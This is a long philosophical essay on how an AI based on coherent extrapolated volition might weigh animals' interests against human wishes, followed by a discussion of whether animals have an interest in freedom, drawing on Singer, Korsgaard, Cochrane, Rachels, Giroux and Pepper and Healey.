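It is less clear what consistency would mean for an interest. Yudkowsky's example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. A hen may behave like that, but her interests don't contradict themselves in the same way. She may be better off warm and better off with room to move, and if no barn offers both, the conflict comes from the limits of the barns. If we don't know which matters more to her, the AI has reason to be cautious, as it does when it can't predict what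 a person would want.

A hen has no settled philosophy, but her interests can still gain weight from strong emotion. A person's wish can gain weight from both. Whether that is fair depends on why philosophy should add weight. If the reason is that people are unlikely to abandon a wish they have thought through, a hen's interest in not being hurt deserves the same credit, because it is at least as lasting. If the reason is that people's considered judgments deserve respect, it doesn't apply to hens, because they make no such judgments.

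Some interests resemble objections, which count more easily than positive demands. Yudkowsky favors objections because he doesn't trust an extrapolation enough to push people toward something they can't understand. We should trust our guesses about hens even less, so his reason supports protecting them from probable harm more than rebuilding the countryside to suit them. But many hens are already in cages, and an AI reluctant to change things would leave them there. Their interest in getting out should therefore count as an objection to a future with cages, even though meeting it requires the AI to act.

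### Adding animal welfare to the total

One design treats the welfare of animals as an extra quantity. For each possible action *x*, the AI works out *V(x)*, the net support for the action among people's extrapolated volitions, and *A(x)*, the total change it would make to animals' welfare. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

*V(x) + r × A(x)*

where *r* is the number of units of human wish that one unit of animal welfare is worth. The AI needs to know which animals an action affects and how much better or worse off each would be. Someone also has to choose *r*.

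This formula simplifies CEV, which isn't a plain sum. CEV is supposed to leave options open where people's volitions conflict or the AI can't predict them. But the animal term is nearly always higher for one option than for another. If people were evenly divided between two fields for a music festival, a slight difference in how it would affect the earthworms under each field would decide the location. The designers could have the AI ignore small differences in animal welfare, but they would then have to define "small".

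A total can also grow because there are more animals. An AI might fill a continent with contented hens because each adds a little to *A(x)*, even if nobody wanted them and no existing hen was better off. Counting only animals that already exist would prevent this, but it would ignore suffering that the AI was about to create, as Moret's rule about future beings does. The AI might do better to count the suffering of future animals without treating their happiness as a reason to create them. Some philosophers would find that asymmetry hard to defend.

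Yudkowsky's objection to programming an AI with a short list of moral principles also applies here. He imagines human values as a sum of hundreds of components, of which the programmers have copied only ten, and badly, so the AI disregards the rest. If the designers measured a hen's welfare only by pain, hunger and fear, the AI might keep her sedated and well fed in a box, where she would score very well but do almost nothing that hens normally do.

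### Limits on what people's wishes can direct

The designers could instead let people's volitions decide, but forbid the AI to carry out any wish that would push an animal's welfare below some floor. In the same notation, the AI would maximize *V(x)* using only actions that leave every animal at or above its floor.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) works out the mathematics of a similar rule for people. It treats alignment as a problem of social choice, which means combining conflicting preferences into one decision. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. Designers can then look for the best point in a convex set of possible impacts on people (a set that contains every mixture of its members). This makes it fairly easy to maximize total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or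 group. The paper illustrates such rules with real human preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

A hen could also have a cap on the harm done to her, but someone would have to estimate her utility because she can't answer questions about trolley problems. The designers would also have to choose whether to cap harm to each hen or to hens as a group. A group cap could allow a farm to make five hundred hens miserable if the rest did slightly better. An individual cap might be impossible to respect if it covered every animal, since plowing a field kills mice. If no action respected all the caps, the AI would have to either stop acting or break a cap, and it would need another rule to decide what to do.

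Limits still imply a rate *r*, but an extreme one. A hen's welfare has no weight while it stays above the floor, and no human wish can outweigh it once it falls below. If a practice sets each hen back by 5 units, a cap of 4 per hen forbids it however many people want it and however badly, while a cap of 6 permits it for any number of hens.

Yudkowsky refuses to build a Bill of Rights into CEV, and his reasons would apply to these limits. When a questioner worried that 80% of people might vote to exclude the other 20%, Yudkowsky replied that he could not rule this out without taking over the world himself. An AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who think it is, and they may be a minority. He expects the system that replaces the initial one to have a Bill of Rights, but he says that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. The most he allows is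 a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the AI from going ahead.

One of Yudkowsky's examples makes this position harder to accept where animals are concerned. He imagines that most people are selfish and pass a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The rule wouldn't hurt anyone who had voted for it, and he admits that CEV might produce it. He replies that either humanity or the programmers must decide humanity's future. But torturing a newly created mind goes beyond deciding one's own future, and a limit that protects such minds, or hens, mainly restricts what people may do to others.

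His worry about mistakes remains, since programmers might protect oysters forever and later learn that oysters feel nothing. They could let a strong agreement among extrapolated volitions remove a limit, but only if people wanted it removed because it rested on a mistake about what was good or bad for the animals, not because they found it inconvenient. The AI would have to find out why people wanted the change. Yudkowsky already expects it to do something similar with Fred, whose stated reason for wanting to kill Steve hides hatred. But people would still judge the evidence, and they could deceive themselves about hens as Fred does about Steve.

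### A trustee who argues for the hens

CEV models people as they would develop together, partly by arguing. The designers could add someone to those arguments to speak for the hens, as a trustee speaks for a client who can't give instructions. Whenever people's wishes began to settle on a plan, the trustee would explain how the plan would affect hens and propose changes. He would need good evidence about hens and a mandate that specifies what he may give up on their behalf.

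If the trustee can only speak, the designers need no rate of exchange. He might change what many people want, since many know little about how farmers keep hens. But people could also listen to him and still want cheap eggs. If the trustee also has votes, the designers have to decide how many votes 50,000 hens should get, which amounts to choosing *r*. If he has a veto, they again have to set limits, by deciding which harms are bad enough for him to use it.

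Suppose instead that the trustee has to bargain. What each side gets from a bargain depends largely on what happens if they fail to agree. If the talks fail, the hens stay on the farms they live on now, and they have nothing to withhold. The designers would have to give the trustee a better starting point, perhaps by assuming that nobody may keep hens if there is no agreement, which would help the hens more than most of his arguments.

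The trustee could also mislead the others. People gain nothing by overstating how much they want something, because the AI learns this by modeling their minds. But the trustee could overstate the hens' suffering, or understate it if the egg industry had influenced his appointment. The AI should therefore check his claims against the evidence, perhaps with a second trustee paid to find errors in both directions.

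It is also uncertain whom the trustee represents. A single trustee for all hens might accept worse conditions for some in return for better ones for others. If each hen had her own trustee, none could make that trade without betraying his client. But coordinating 50,000 trustees would be hard, even for a computer.

### A thousand people and fifty thousand hens

Suppose a thousand people want a farming practice that makes eggs a little cheaper. Each wants it with strength 2, on a scale where 10 is the strongest wish a person can have. The practice makes each of 50,000 hens worse off by 5 units, on a scale where 10 units takes a hen from an ordinary day to the worst condition she could be in. Nobody else cares either way.

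The people's wishes come to 1,000 × 2 = 2,000, and the hens' setbacks come to 50,000 × 5 = 250,000. If the AI adds them up, counting one unit of hen welfare as *r* units of human wish, it forbids the practice when *r* is above 2,000 ÷ 250,000 = 0.008 and allows it when *r* is below that.

The example doesn't determine the rate. The AI can study the people to learn how much they want cheaper eggs compared with other things they want, and study the hens to learn how bad the practice is for them compared with other things that happen to them. It might find that the hens will push through a heavier door to avoid the practice than to reach food. But neither study compares a person's wish with a hen's setback. Even the break-even rate of 0.008 depends on the units. If we had measured the hens' setbacks on a scale of 0 to 100, the same setback would be 50 units each and the break-even rate would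 be 0.0008.

If we used people's extrapolated volitions to set the rate, the hens' interests would count only as much as people wanted them to, as they do under ordinary CEV.

People's wishes may already include some concern for the hens. Suppose each person would want the practice with strength 3 if it hurt no animals, but wants it with strength 2 because it hurts hens. If the AI counts the 2 and then subtracts something for the hens, it counts part of the harm to them twice. Using 3 instead avoids this and raises the break-even rate to 0.012. But the AI would then be calculating what these people want by ignoring something they sincerely care about, which seems odd for CEV.

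Giving objections more weight also changes the answer. If the designers treat the hens' setbacks as objections and double their weight, the break-even rate in the original example falls to 0.004. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's reasons for favoring objections whether doubling is too much or too little.

### Equal consideration

Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests offers a way to choose. It gives equal weight to equal interests, regardless of species. It doesn't require treating a hen like a person. Singer points out that a slap that would hurt a baby might barely bother a horse. But some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and there is as much reason to prevent that blow as the slap.

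If a unit of hen welfare were as large as a unit of human welfare, and a unit of human wish stood for a unit of human welfare, *r* would be 1 and the hens would win by 250,000 to 2,000. If a hen's unit were only a hundredth as large, they would still win by 2,500 to 2,000. The principle doesn't set the size of a hen's unit, which depends on how intensely hens can feel. Rethink Priorities, a research group, has estimated the capacity for pleasure and suffering of several species, including pigs. Its median estimate for pigs was 0.515 of a human's capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 0.005 to 1.031. If the example used pigs and took *r* from these figures, the median would be more than sixty times the break-even rate, but the bottom of the range would fall just below it.

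The principle also compares interests with interests, whereas CEV uses wishes. A woman may want her town to preserve a chapel that she will never visit. Her wish may have a strength of 2 even though she has little or no interest, in Singer's sense, in the outcome. To apply the principle directly, the AI would have to replace people's wishes with their interests too, and it would then no longer be following their volitions.

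People might link the two scales, since they have wishes and can also be hurt. If people on average wanted to avoid a broken leg with strength 8, the AI could start by giving a hen's broken leg the same weight, then adjust it for how badly a broken leg hurts a hen. This should work reasonably well for pain, hunger and fear, which people share with hens, but much less well for dust bathing. A person's wish to avoid a broken leg also includes worries about work and money that a hen doesn't have, so the AI would have to separate those out.

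Programmers who count only human wishes give the hens' welfare a rate of zero, apart from what people wish for them, and they have to defend that choice as much as programmers who set the rate at 1. A defender of CEV may object that equal consideration is one moral view among many and that writing it in would impose it on everybody, but the same is true of a rate of zero. The defender could still say that most people would accept zero for now, whereas equal consideration would require enormous changes to farming. That may be a good practical reason for the programmers to move slowly, but it doesn't show that the hens' pain matters less.

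Others believe it is acceptable for people to favor their own kind, as parents favor their children. A mother can reasonably buy her son a bicycle with money that would do more good elsewhere, but she may not break another child's arm to get him one. Partiality is therefore a better defense of giving people priority in spending than of hurting hens for slightly cheaper eggs.

### One person against one hen

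Korsgaard thinks we can't add goods that belong to different creatures, so she would reject the totals in the example, since no hen suffers 250,000 units of anything. She would also object to choosing a rate by saying that a person matters a hundred times as much as a hen.

The AI still has to allow the practice or forbid it. If it can't add, it might compare individuals one at a time to see whether any hen stands to lose more than any person does. It would still have to compare a hen's setback with a person's wish, but the number of hens and people would no longer matter. One hen's setback of 5 units outweighs one person's wish of strength 2 when *r* is greater than 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

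| Value of *r* | Adding everyone up (people: 2,000) | Comparing one hen with one person (person: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Hens: 250. The AI allows it. | Hen: 0.005. The AI allows it. |
| 0.1 | Hens: 25,000. The AI forbids it. | Hen: 0.5. The AI allows it. |
| 1 | Hens: 250,000. The AI forbids it. | Hen: 5. The AI forbids it. |

When *r* is between 0.008 and 0.4, hens therefore do worse if the AI compares individuals instead of adding, because adding takes into account how many hens there are. But suppose a billion people each wanted, with strength 2, to watch a video of someone hurting one hen by 5 units. If the AI added, it would protect her only if *r* were above 400 million. If it compared individuals, *r* would still only need to be above 0.4. So comparing individuals protects a single animal from a large crowd with a trivial wish, but it ignores how many animals a practice harms.

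Most people will find it hard to accept either that entertaining enough people could justify hurting a hen or that hurting 50,000 hens is no harder to justify than hurting one. A compromise would add up setbacks only when each is serious enough compared with what is at stake on the other side. The billion viewers, who would each lose only a moment's amusement, could then never outweigh the hen, while serious injuries to 50,000 hens would count for more than a serious injury to one. But this rule needs a threshold for seriousness, and it gives odd results near that threshold, where making each injury slightly worse can suddenly make the number of hens matter.

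Korsgaard's doubt also applies to how CEV treats people, because coherence increases with the number of people who share a wish and with how strongly they want it, which looks like adding across individuals. A defender of CEV can answer that counting wishes is like counting votes. When a town votes for a swimming pool, the clerk adds up the ballots without supposing that the pool's total goodness equals the number of votes for it. Korsgaard could accept this for people, who make laws together and need some way to settle disagreements. But hens don't vote, so their setbacks can't be added in on the same grounds.

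Her view fits better with limits on what may be done to animals than with adding up interests. She opposes experiments on animals as well as killing them for food, and she doesn't weigh the animals' losses against the number of people who want meat. But limits that strict would leave very little of current farming in place, and an AI would still need some way to choose when it couldn't avoid harming one animal or another.

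### What recent proposals use as input

Few proposals about animals and AI concern CEV directly, and most deal with systems that companies are already building. In one of the more cautious proposals, *AI Alignment*, Tse, Moret and colleagues, including Singer (2025), argue that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare, because people ought to prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice. This principle works like a limit that gives way when the sacrifice for people is large enough. It would probably forbid the practice in the invented example, since a thousand people would lose only a small saving on eggs. It needs no exact rate, but somebody has to judge which sacrifices are significant. In a 2026 reply to critics, which PhilPeople lists, they say that they chose a "basic" level for practical reasons and not because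 animals deserve no more.

The standard method of training language models on human ratings of their answers gives animals no direct influence. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) cites Tse and colleagues, who claim that this and other current methods leave animals out altogether and predict that models will therefore spread harmful attitudes toward animals. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align*, a campaign statement, asks developers to include animals' interests among the principles that guide training, and argues that deciding whose harms count is a moral rather than a technical choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and calls for explicitly weighing human prosperity against the flourishing of animals.

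A developer who accepts this may still prefer not to write down a rate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and gives considerations for Claude to weigh. If animals' interests were one of those considerations, nobody would choose *r* in advance. But the model's decisions in cases like the hens would still imply a rate, perhaps a different one each time, and the developers could find it only by testing the model.

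There is some reason to expect the implied rate to be low for hens. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that current models tend to value animals less than humans, and farmed animals less than other animals. The models were good at recognizing statements that discriminate by species but often judged them morally acceptable. The paper suggests, but doesn't claim to prove, that the models learn this bias from human writing and from training that favors human preferences. An AI that learned from the same material how much a hen's pain matters might therefore repeat the judgments that led people to cage hens.

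*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tries to change these attitudes by training models on additional documents that associate a helpful, honest assistant with compassion for animals. It also introduces a 26-question test of how models reason about animal welfare, covering 13 ethical dimensions. The input is text, much of it written by other models, and the choice of writing model substantially affected the result. The method is therefore a risky way to find out how much hens matter, though it may be a good way to make a model care about whatever answer we reach by other means.

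Regulators have mostly asked companies to consider harm to animals without saying how to measure it. According to *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Union's 2024 AI Act doesn't mention animals, but its voluntary 2025 code of practice gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what companies should look for. A company's risk assessment could be used to set limits, as long as someone who knows about animals wrote it.

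Animals could supply some of the evidence. Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* summarizes an earlier paper that considers aligning AI with animals' intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, or their wellbeing. Intentions are hard to use without a way to communicate with the animals. Behavior can show, for example, that an animal wants to forage and roam, and the paper suggests that an AI might infer animals' long-term values from enough such data. *AI for One Welfare* warns that AI tools for assessing farm animals' welfare may follow unstated ethical principles. A tool built to protect a farm's income might count a hen as doing well because she is laying, while one built to detect suffering might detect her limp. The hen's own choices would give the AI evidence that doesn't depend on either purpose, but they can be bad for her, and someone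 would have to decide when to overrule them.

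## Does an animal lose anything if its interests are served but its choices are not followed?

Suppose an automatic system looks after a dog so well that the dog is healthy and never hungry, lonely or bored. But whenever the dog sets off to do something, the system steers it into something else that it will enjoy at least as much. When the dog heads for the garden, a ball rolls down the hall and the dog chases the ball instead. When the dog heads for the sofa, the floor by the radiator warms up and the dog lies down there. The dog doesn't notice the steering, and it soon forgets what it was about to do.

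A woman who lived this way would have lost something important, even if she never found out, but it's less obvious that the dog has. The system serves the dog perfectly if an animal's interests concern only how its life feels and how long it lasts. But if the dog also has an interest in directing its own life, the system sets that interest back many times a day.

### Suffering, life and freedom

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane thinks freedom is good for most animals only because of the other good things it brings them. In *Animal rights and animal experiments*, Cochrane (2007) uses Raz's interest theory of rights to ask which of an animal's interests could support a right not to be used in experiments. Cochrane thinks the strength of an interest depends on how valuable the good is for the individual and how closely memories, desires and character link the individual now to the later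 self who will receive it.

Animals have a strong interest in not suffering. Their links to their future selves are weaker than those of most adult humans, so a woman may have a stronger interest than her dog in not getting arthritis in old age. But her interest in not having arthritis now is no stronger than the dog's. Cochrane concludes that animals have a right against painful experiments.

They also have an interest in staying alive, because they would have further pleasant experiences if they lived. He considers this interest weak, since a dog doesn't look forward to next weekend, has no long-term projects and has only loose links to the dog it will be next year. Even so, he thinks it supports a right not to be killed in experiments. By his measure, babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities have an equally weak interest in staying alive, and he finds it horrific to suggest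 that researchers may kill them painlessly.

To test the interest in freedom, Cochrane imagines that researchers anesthetize a sleeping woman without her knowledge and experiment on her. She feels nothing, remembers nothing and suffers no effect on her health. Most people would still say that the researchers wronged her, and Cochrane agrees, because adults have an interest in leading lives they have freely chosen. Animals make choices, but they can't reflect on them or on their reasons, which leaves them "locked into" their goals. He thinks that if researchers did the same to a rat born in the laboratory, they would not harm it. He concludes that animals have no general right against being used in experiments, although nearly all actual experiments are wrong because they hurt or kill the animals.

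Cochrane accepts that harmless experiments on babies and on adults with severe cognitive disabilities would sometimes be permissible too, provided that researchers took their families' wishes into account. In defense of this view, he points out that parents already dress babies in outfits and hold naming ceremonies that do the babies no good. But these parents are treating the baby as one of the family, whereas researchers would be treating it as equipment. Many people will still object to the experiments. If they are right, either someone without autonomy can have an interest in freedom, or using someone can be wrong for another reason. Cochrane's critics have explored both possibilities.

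### Why Cochrane ties freedom to autonomy

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that freedom matters to humans for reasons beyond making them happy or letting them get what they want. He gives two examples. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, is happy, but he doesn't know that his life is a television program and that his wife and friends are actors. A slave gets what she wants, but her upbringing has taught her to want nothing more than to serve her master. Cochrane thinks that both would be better off free.

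He infers that humans have an *intrinsic* interest in freedom, meaning that freedom is good for them in itself. He attributes this to their autonomy, which he defines as the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Truman's producers and the slave's master prevent Truman and the slave from using that ability.

The slave is the better example because Truman's life also goes badly in another way. His wife only pretends to love him, which would be bad for him even if he could go wherever he liked.

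Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, sets out Cochrane's argument roughly as follows:

1. Someone has a moral right to freedom only if they have a strong enough intrinsic interest in it.
2. Having an intrinsic interest in freedom means that freedom by itself makes one's life go better.
3. Freedom by itself makes life go better only for autonomous beings.
4. Non-human animals are not autonomous.
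5. So they have no intrinsic interest in freedom, and no moral right to it.

Cochrane leaves open whether great apes and cetaceans are exceptions to the fourth premise. Tom Regan's idea of *preference autonomy* challenges that premise more broadly. An animal has preference autonomy if it has preferences and can act to satisfy them, whether or not it can reflect on them. Most dogs are autonomous in this sense. Cochrane answers that even if animals have preference autonomy, it doesn't give them an intrinsic interest in freedom.

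The example of the devoted slave seems to support him, since she acts on her own preferences all day and is still unfree. She lacks the chance to reconsider those preferences, and a dog could never use that chance. But the example shows only that acting on one's preferences isn't all that is valuable in human freedom, not that it has no value. Suppose a second slave is just as devoted, but her master also decides when she sits, which way she turns her head and whether she scratches an itch. She seems to have lost something that the first slave still has, and a dog could lose it too.

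Cochrane also rejects the suggestion that freedom is good for animals because it lets them behave as their species naturally does. A stag that fights its rivals may be a better specimen, but if it is badly injured, fighting hasn't made its life better for the stag itself.

### Looking for a relevant difference

In *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*, Rachels (1976) takes rights that humans have and asks what each one is based on. He argues that rabbits share the human right not to be tortured, because they too can suffer, but not the right to worship as they please, because that right depends on having religious beliefs. He takes freedom to mean doing as one pleases without external constraint, which a lion can do on the savanna but not in a zoo.

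Rachels considers two possible bases for a human right to freedom. One is that freedom is good in itself. If so, he says, it is good for any animal that can want to act one way rather than another. This conclusion conflicts with Cochrane's third premise, but Rachels gives no argument that freedom is good in itself, and he notes that few philosophers would be content to say only that.

The other basis is that losing freedom damages people's other interests, and it damages animals' other interests too. Rachels cites a pathologist who found sharply increased rates of heart disease, cancer and ulcers in animals at a Philadelphia zoo. Rachels concludes that animals that suffer in captivity have at least a presumptive right to freedom. This conflicts with Cochrane's first premise, because the right doesn't require an intrinsic interest in freedom. How much freedom an animal needs depends on the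 kind of animal. Lions may have to live in the wild, chickens may do well in a large enclosure, and most insects may have no interest in freedom at all. But the steered dog has no complaint on this basis, because the steering damages none of its other interests.

Rachels also replies to those who think human freedom is special because only humans can act morally. He describes a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling either of two chains, one of which also gave another monkey a severe electric shock. In three series of tests, 25 of 33 monkeys went hungry rather than cause the shock, and one ate nothing for twelve days. Rachels calls this compassion, and argues that stopping an animal from acting on compassion is as objectionable as stopping a person from acting on moral judgment.

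This is a good answer to someone who values moral motives. It is less effective against Cochrane, because a monkey can be moved by another's pain without being able to ask what sort of life it wants.

### Freedom as a way of finding out

Schmidt grants, for the sake of argument, that Cochrane is right about intrinsic interests. But he rejects a further assumption, which he calls Elimination, that if freedom is only a means to other goods, people can provide those goods directly and disregard freedom. On that assumption, zookeepers who know their bears are bored could give them puzzles without enlarging the enclosure.

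Schmidt argues that nobody knows in advance which goods freedom will bring. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Carter, in which two people want to be teachers. One could also become a lawyer, a politician or an accountant, while the other can only teach or do nothing. Their situations look equally good today, but people's tastes change more than they expect, so the person with more options is more likely to be satisfied in ten years.

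An animal's tastes change. An old dog may come to prefer the cool kitchen tiles to its bed, and if the doors are open it will discover this for itself. A keeper working from a list of what dogs need might never think of the tiles. This is a strong reason to give animals room to choose, even for people who care only about welfare. But it gets weaker as the keeper's knowledge improves, because an AI that could model the dog in detail might predict the new preference before the dog discovered it.

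Giroux (2016), in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, claims that animals have a right to freedom, a claim Schmidt doesn't make. Giroux rejects the "positive" conception of liberty, on which being free means governing oneself, in favor of a negative or republican one. Negative liberty is the absence of interference, and republican liberty is the absence of domination. On the republican view, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Giroux thinks that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty that deserves the protection of a right, which contradicts Cochrane's third premise.

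Cochrane discusses all three conceptions of liberty, so changing the definition doesn't by itself refute him. He can agree that a caged bird lacks negative liberty and still ask why that is bad for the bird if it is content. Giroux's case therefore depends on the claim that agency is enough to make a lack of liberty bad for an animal. Republican liberty is also harder to apply to animals. A woman whose husband has the legal power to lock her up may watch his moods even if he never uses that power, but Schmidt asks why an animal should care about a power that nobody exercises.

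Hadley (2013), in *Liberty and valuing sentient life*, appeals to the public's widespread concern about animal pain to argue that animals have an intrinsic interest in liberty. But Cochrane shares that concern, and it is hard to infer from it that an animal needs to be free even when it isn't suffering.

### Control over one's own experience

In *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey give a reason to think that agency is enough. They describe Esther, a house pig who spends her mornings rooting in the garden and playing with her toys. Esther usually knows better than anyone whether she feels like playing, so following her choices tends to be good for her. They also think that controlling her day is itself part of a good life for her, although they allow that only beings who can plan and reflect may get the full value of self-determination.

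Healey and Pepper develop this view in a later paper, *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (2025), which draws on the work of Seana Shiffrin. Nobody else can live through our experience for us, and Shiffrin thinks this makes it fitting for us to control what that experience contains. She observes that adults have a right to decide whether to have another beer or a third chocolate bar, even when they aren't the best judges of what is good for them and the choice has nothing to do with their idea of a good life. Cochrane's account of freedom doesn't obviously explain why such small choices matter.

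He could reply that an adult *could* reflect on her drinking and change her habits, so even the beer is part of a life she governs. A harder case for him is a woman with advanced dementia who likes the chair by the window. Every morning an aide moves her to a different chair for no particular reason, and she soon settles. She can no longer revise her idea of a good life, and she may never have had a view about chairs when she could. Most people would still want the aide to leave her where she is. This may be partly because they suspect the move upsets her a little. If we are sure it doesn't, the objection weakens, but many people will still object.

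Experiments on animals probably can't settle this question. Rats and pigeons often work for food even when they could get identical food without working, which suggests that they like getting things by their own efforts. Cochrane can count this as one more pleasure that a good keeper should provide. To show that control is good for a rat apart from how it feels, someone would need a case in which control makes no difference to how the rat feels, and the rat's behavior in that case would not be evidence either way.

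If Healey and Pepper are right, inspecting farms and zoos only for suffering misses part of what the animals are owed. Pepper draws this conclusion in *Free as a Bird?*

### Assent, dissent and a cat in the snow

Consent is usually what makes it permissible for people to touch, move or operate on one another. Pepper and Healey think that animals can't give it, because consenting means intentionally waiving a right, which requires some idea of rights and permissions. The usual explanation is that animals lack information, but a dog knows what a walk is. Consenting to something is also different from wanting it. A patient may want an operation but refuse it on religious grounds, and then the surgeon must not operate.

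They propose *assent* and *dissent* instead. An animal assents when it willingly goes along with something, for example by jumping into the car when someone opens the door. It dissents by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. Assent counts only if the animal understands what is on offer well enough and has a real chance to refuse. Standing still may count as assent to a pat on the head, but not to being ridden. It isn't always clear whose choice a movement expresses, since a sheep may go through a gate only because the flock did. Saam (2026), in *The Changing Order of Freedom*, discusses the geographer Clemens Driessen's related criticism that many concepts of animal freedom are too individualistic.

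The proposal goes beyond the familiar advice to watch what animals do. Pepper and Healey give the example of Hubert, a stray cat whom a man called Dan feeds through the Canadian winter. Dan opens the door and calls him in, but sometimes Hubert prefers to sit in the snow. Pepper and Healey say that Dan must then leave him alone. Hubert has an interest in deciding where to sit and is competent to decide it, so his choice has authority. Dan may not override it for Hubert's own good, just as a surgeon may not override a competent patient's refusal for the patient's own good. If Hubert's refusal were only evidence about his welfare, Dan could weigh it against what he knows about frostbite and traffic, and might reasonably carry him inside.

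Hubert's authority has limits. When a deadly virus spreads among the local cats, Dan may catch him and have him vaccinated, because Hubert can't understand why the vaccine matters. His resistance still counts, partly because the capture will frighten him and partly because getting what he wants may be good for him in itself. Sometimes that is enough to decide the matter. If a cat is terrified of the vet and the operation would relieve only a minor discomfort, its owner should probably skip the operation.

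It is hard to say where competence ends. Hubert feels the cold, but he probably understands frostbite no better than he understands a virus. Pepper and Healey say that he knows the dangers of the street from experience. He may be competent to make some quite dangerous choices if such experience is enough, but very few if he has to understand every important fact.

The problem grows with the caretaker's knowledge. Dan knows a few things about Hubert's welfare that Hubert can't grasp, but a very powerful AI would know thousands, including some about where Hubert should sit. If any such fact were enough to make Hubert incompetent, he would have no authority left. Pepper and Healey could say that only serious dangers matter, but then Dan has to look at Hubert's welfare before he knows whether he is allowed to consider it. Doctors also look harder at a patient's competence when more is at stake,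 so this isn't a contradiction, but it makes a cat's authority much more limited than a patient's.

### What is wrong with steering the dog?

Cochrane would find nothing wrong with the system that steers the dog, as long as the dog is healthy and content. He would add that in real life, animals that can't do what they want are usually distressed. Schmidt would doubt that anyone could know the dog was missing nothing, since it might have loved swimming if it had ever reached the pond. But if we stipulate that no other life would have suited the dog better, his argument gives no grounds for objecting on the dog's behalf either.

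Rachels would object only if freedom is good in itself. For Giroux, interfering with an agent sets back its interest in liberty, however well the agent fares. On the republican version, the system would wrong the dog just by being able to steer it, even if it never did so.

Preference autonomy doesn't clearly settle the question. The dog acts on its desires, since it wants the ball once it sees it, but the system has arranged for it to have this new desire. Doing this to a woman would be sinister because it would bypass her judgment about what is worth wanting. But the smell of a rabbit also gives a dog a new desire without involving its judgment, and nobody thinks this makes the dog less free. The system could override the dog more plainly by holding it back with a harness, but then it would be hard to keep the dog content.

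Healey and Pepper can explain why the ball is worse than the rabbit. Their 2025 paper raises three complaints against people's power over pets, one of which is that this power frustrates pets' interest in controlling their own bodies and surroundings. Going into a safe garden is well within a dog's competence, so the system sets this interest back every time it rolls the ball. The system would do nothing wrong by rolling the ball if the gate were open onto a busy road.

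Another complaint is that a totally dependent pet can be seriously harmed if its keeper is careless or cruel. The dog would escape this danger if nobody could ever alter or misuse the system, but no real keeper can promise that.

The remaining complaint is about why anyone has this power in the first place. Healey and Pepper argue that power over an animal is legitimate only if it serves the animal's interests, not those of the person who holds it. They also argue that the holder can't justify the power by pointing to a need he is to blame for creating. They imagine someone who pushes a child into a pond to enjoy giving orders to the rescuers. The rescuers should follow his orders, because the child will drown otherwise, but his power is still illegitimate. They think people who breed dependent animals and then point to that dependence to justify their power are in a similar position, and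 they conclude that there is a strong moral reason to abolish pet keeping. Someone could agree that power over an animal must serve the animal's interests without accepting that conclusion.

That rule also suggests what was wrong with the harmless experiments Cochrane was prepared to allow. The researchers use the rat, or the baby, for purposes that aren't its own, which may be objectionable even if the subject has no interest in freedom.

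It applies to the dog as well. If chasing the ball is only *as* good for the dog as going into the garden, the system has no reason to roll the ball for the dog's sake. It must be doing so for someone else's convenience or for no reason. If chasing the ball is better for the dog, the system has a reason to roll it, and we have to decide how large the benefit must be to justify doing so. For Cochrane, any benefit is enough, but the examples of the beer and the chair by the window suggest that a very small one isn't.

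## What does the target lose when interests replace volition?

When an AI steers a dog away from the garden for its own good, someone else has to decide how much good is enough. Yudkowsky designed CEV to leave programmers as few such questions as possible. Because CEV is based on people's own wishes, programmers don't have to define what is good for people, and people can object when the AI gets them wrong. The values it serves can also change, and the people who control AI might all agree to use it. An AI that acts on animals' interests loses some of each advantage.

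### Neutrality

Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves. It starts with life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure and contentment and has some 25 further items, but it is surely incomplete. The designers of CEV don't have to finish it, because the AI learns what people value by studying their minds. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of a short list with *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from death and distress but disregard their liberty.

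A person's volition can also override a theory of what is good for her. Arbital gives the example of a vegetarian who would enjoy pepperoni pizza more than any other kind. An AI built to give people pleasure would bring her pepperoni, but one that consulted her volition would not, even if its designers had never thought about vegetarians.

A hen can't overrule anyone's theory of her interests, which matters most when people can change what she wants. In *…Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, Thompson uses "blind chickens" for a family of genetic strategies to relieve birds' stress on intensive farms. Breeders could dull the birds' senses, eliminate some of their drives or change their typical behavior.

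Suppose breeders have removed a hen's urges to roam, scratch and bathe in dust. She sits quietly in a small cage, and eats, drinks and lays. She is never frustrated, but she never enjoys anything much. We can compare her with two ordinary hens. One lives in the same kind of cage and is frustrated for most of the day. The other lives in a yard and enjoys herself, but is sometimes frightened by hawks and chased from the feeder.

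| Theory of welfare | Ordinary hen, cage | Altered hen, cage | Ordinary hen, yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | Worst | In between | Best |
| Share of desires satisfied | Worst | Best | In between |
| Natural functioning | Poor | Poor | Best |

An AI that went by pleasure would give hens yards if it could, and alter the hens if it couldn't. One that went by desires would alter the hens even if yards were plentiful, because an altered hen gets everything she wants. One that went by natural functioning would see no point in altering them, since a hen that never walks or scratches isn't living as hens do, whether or not she minds.

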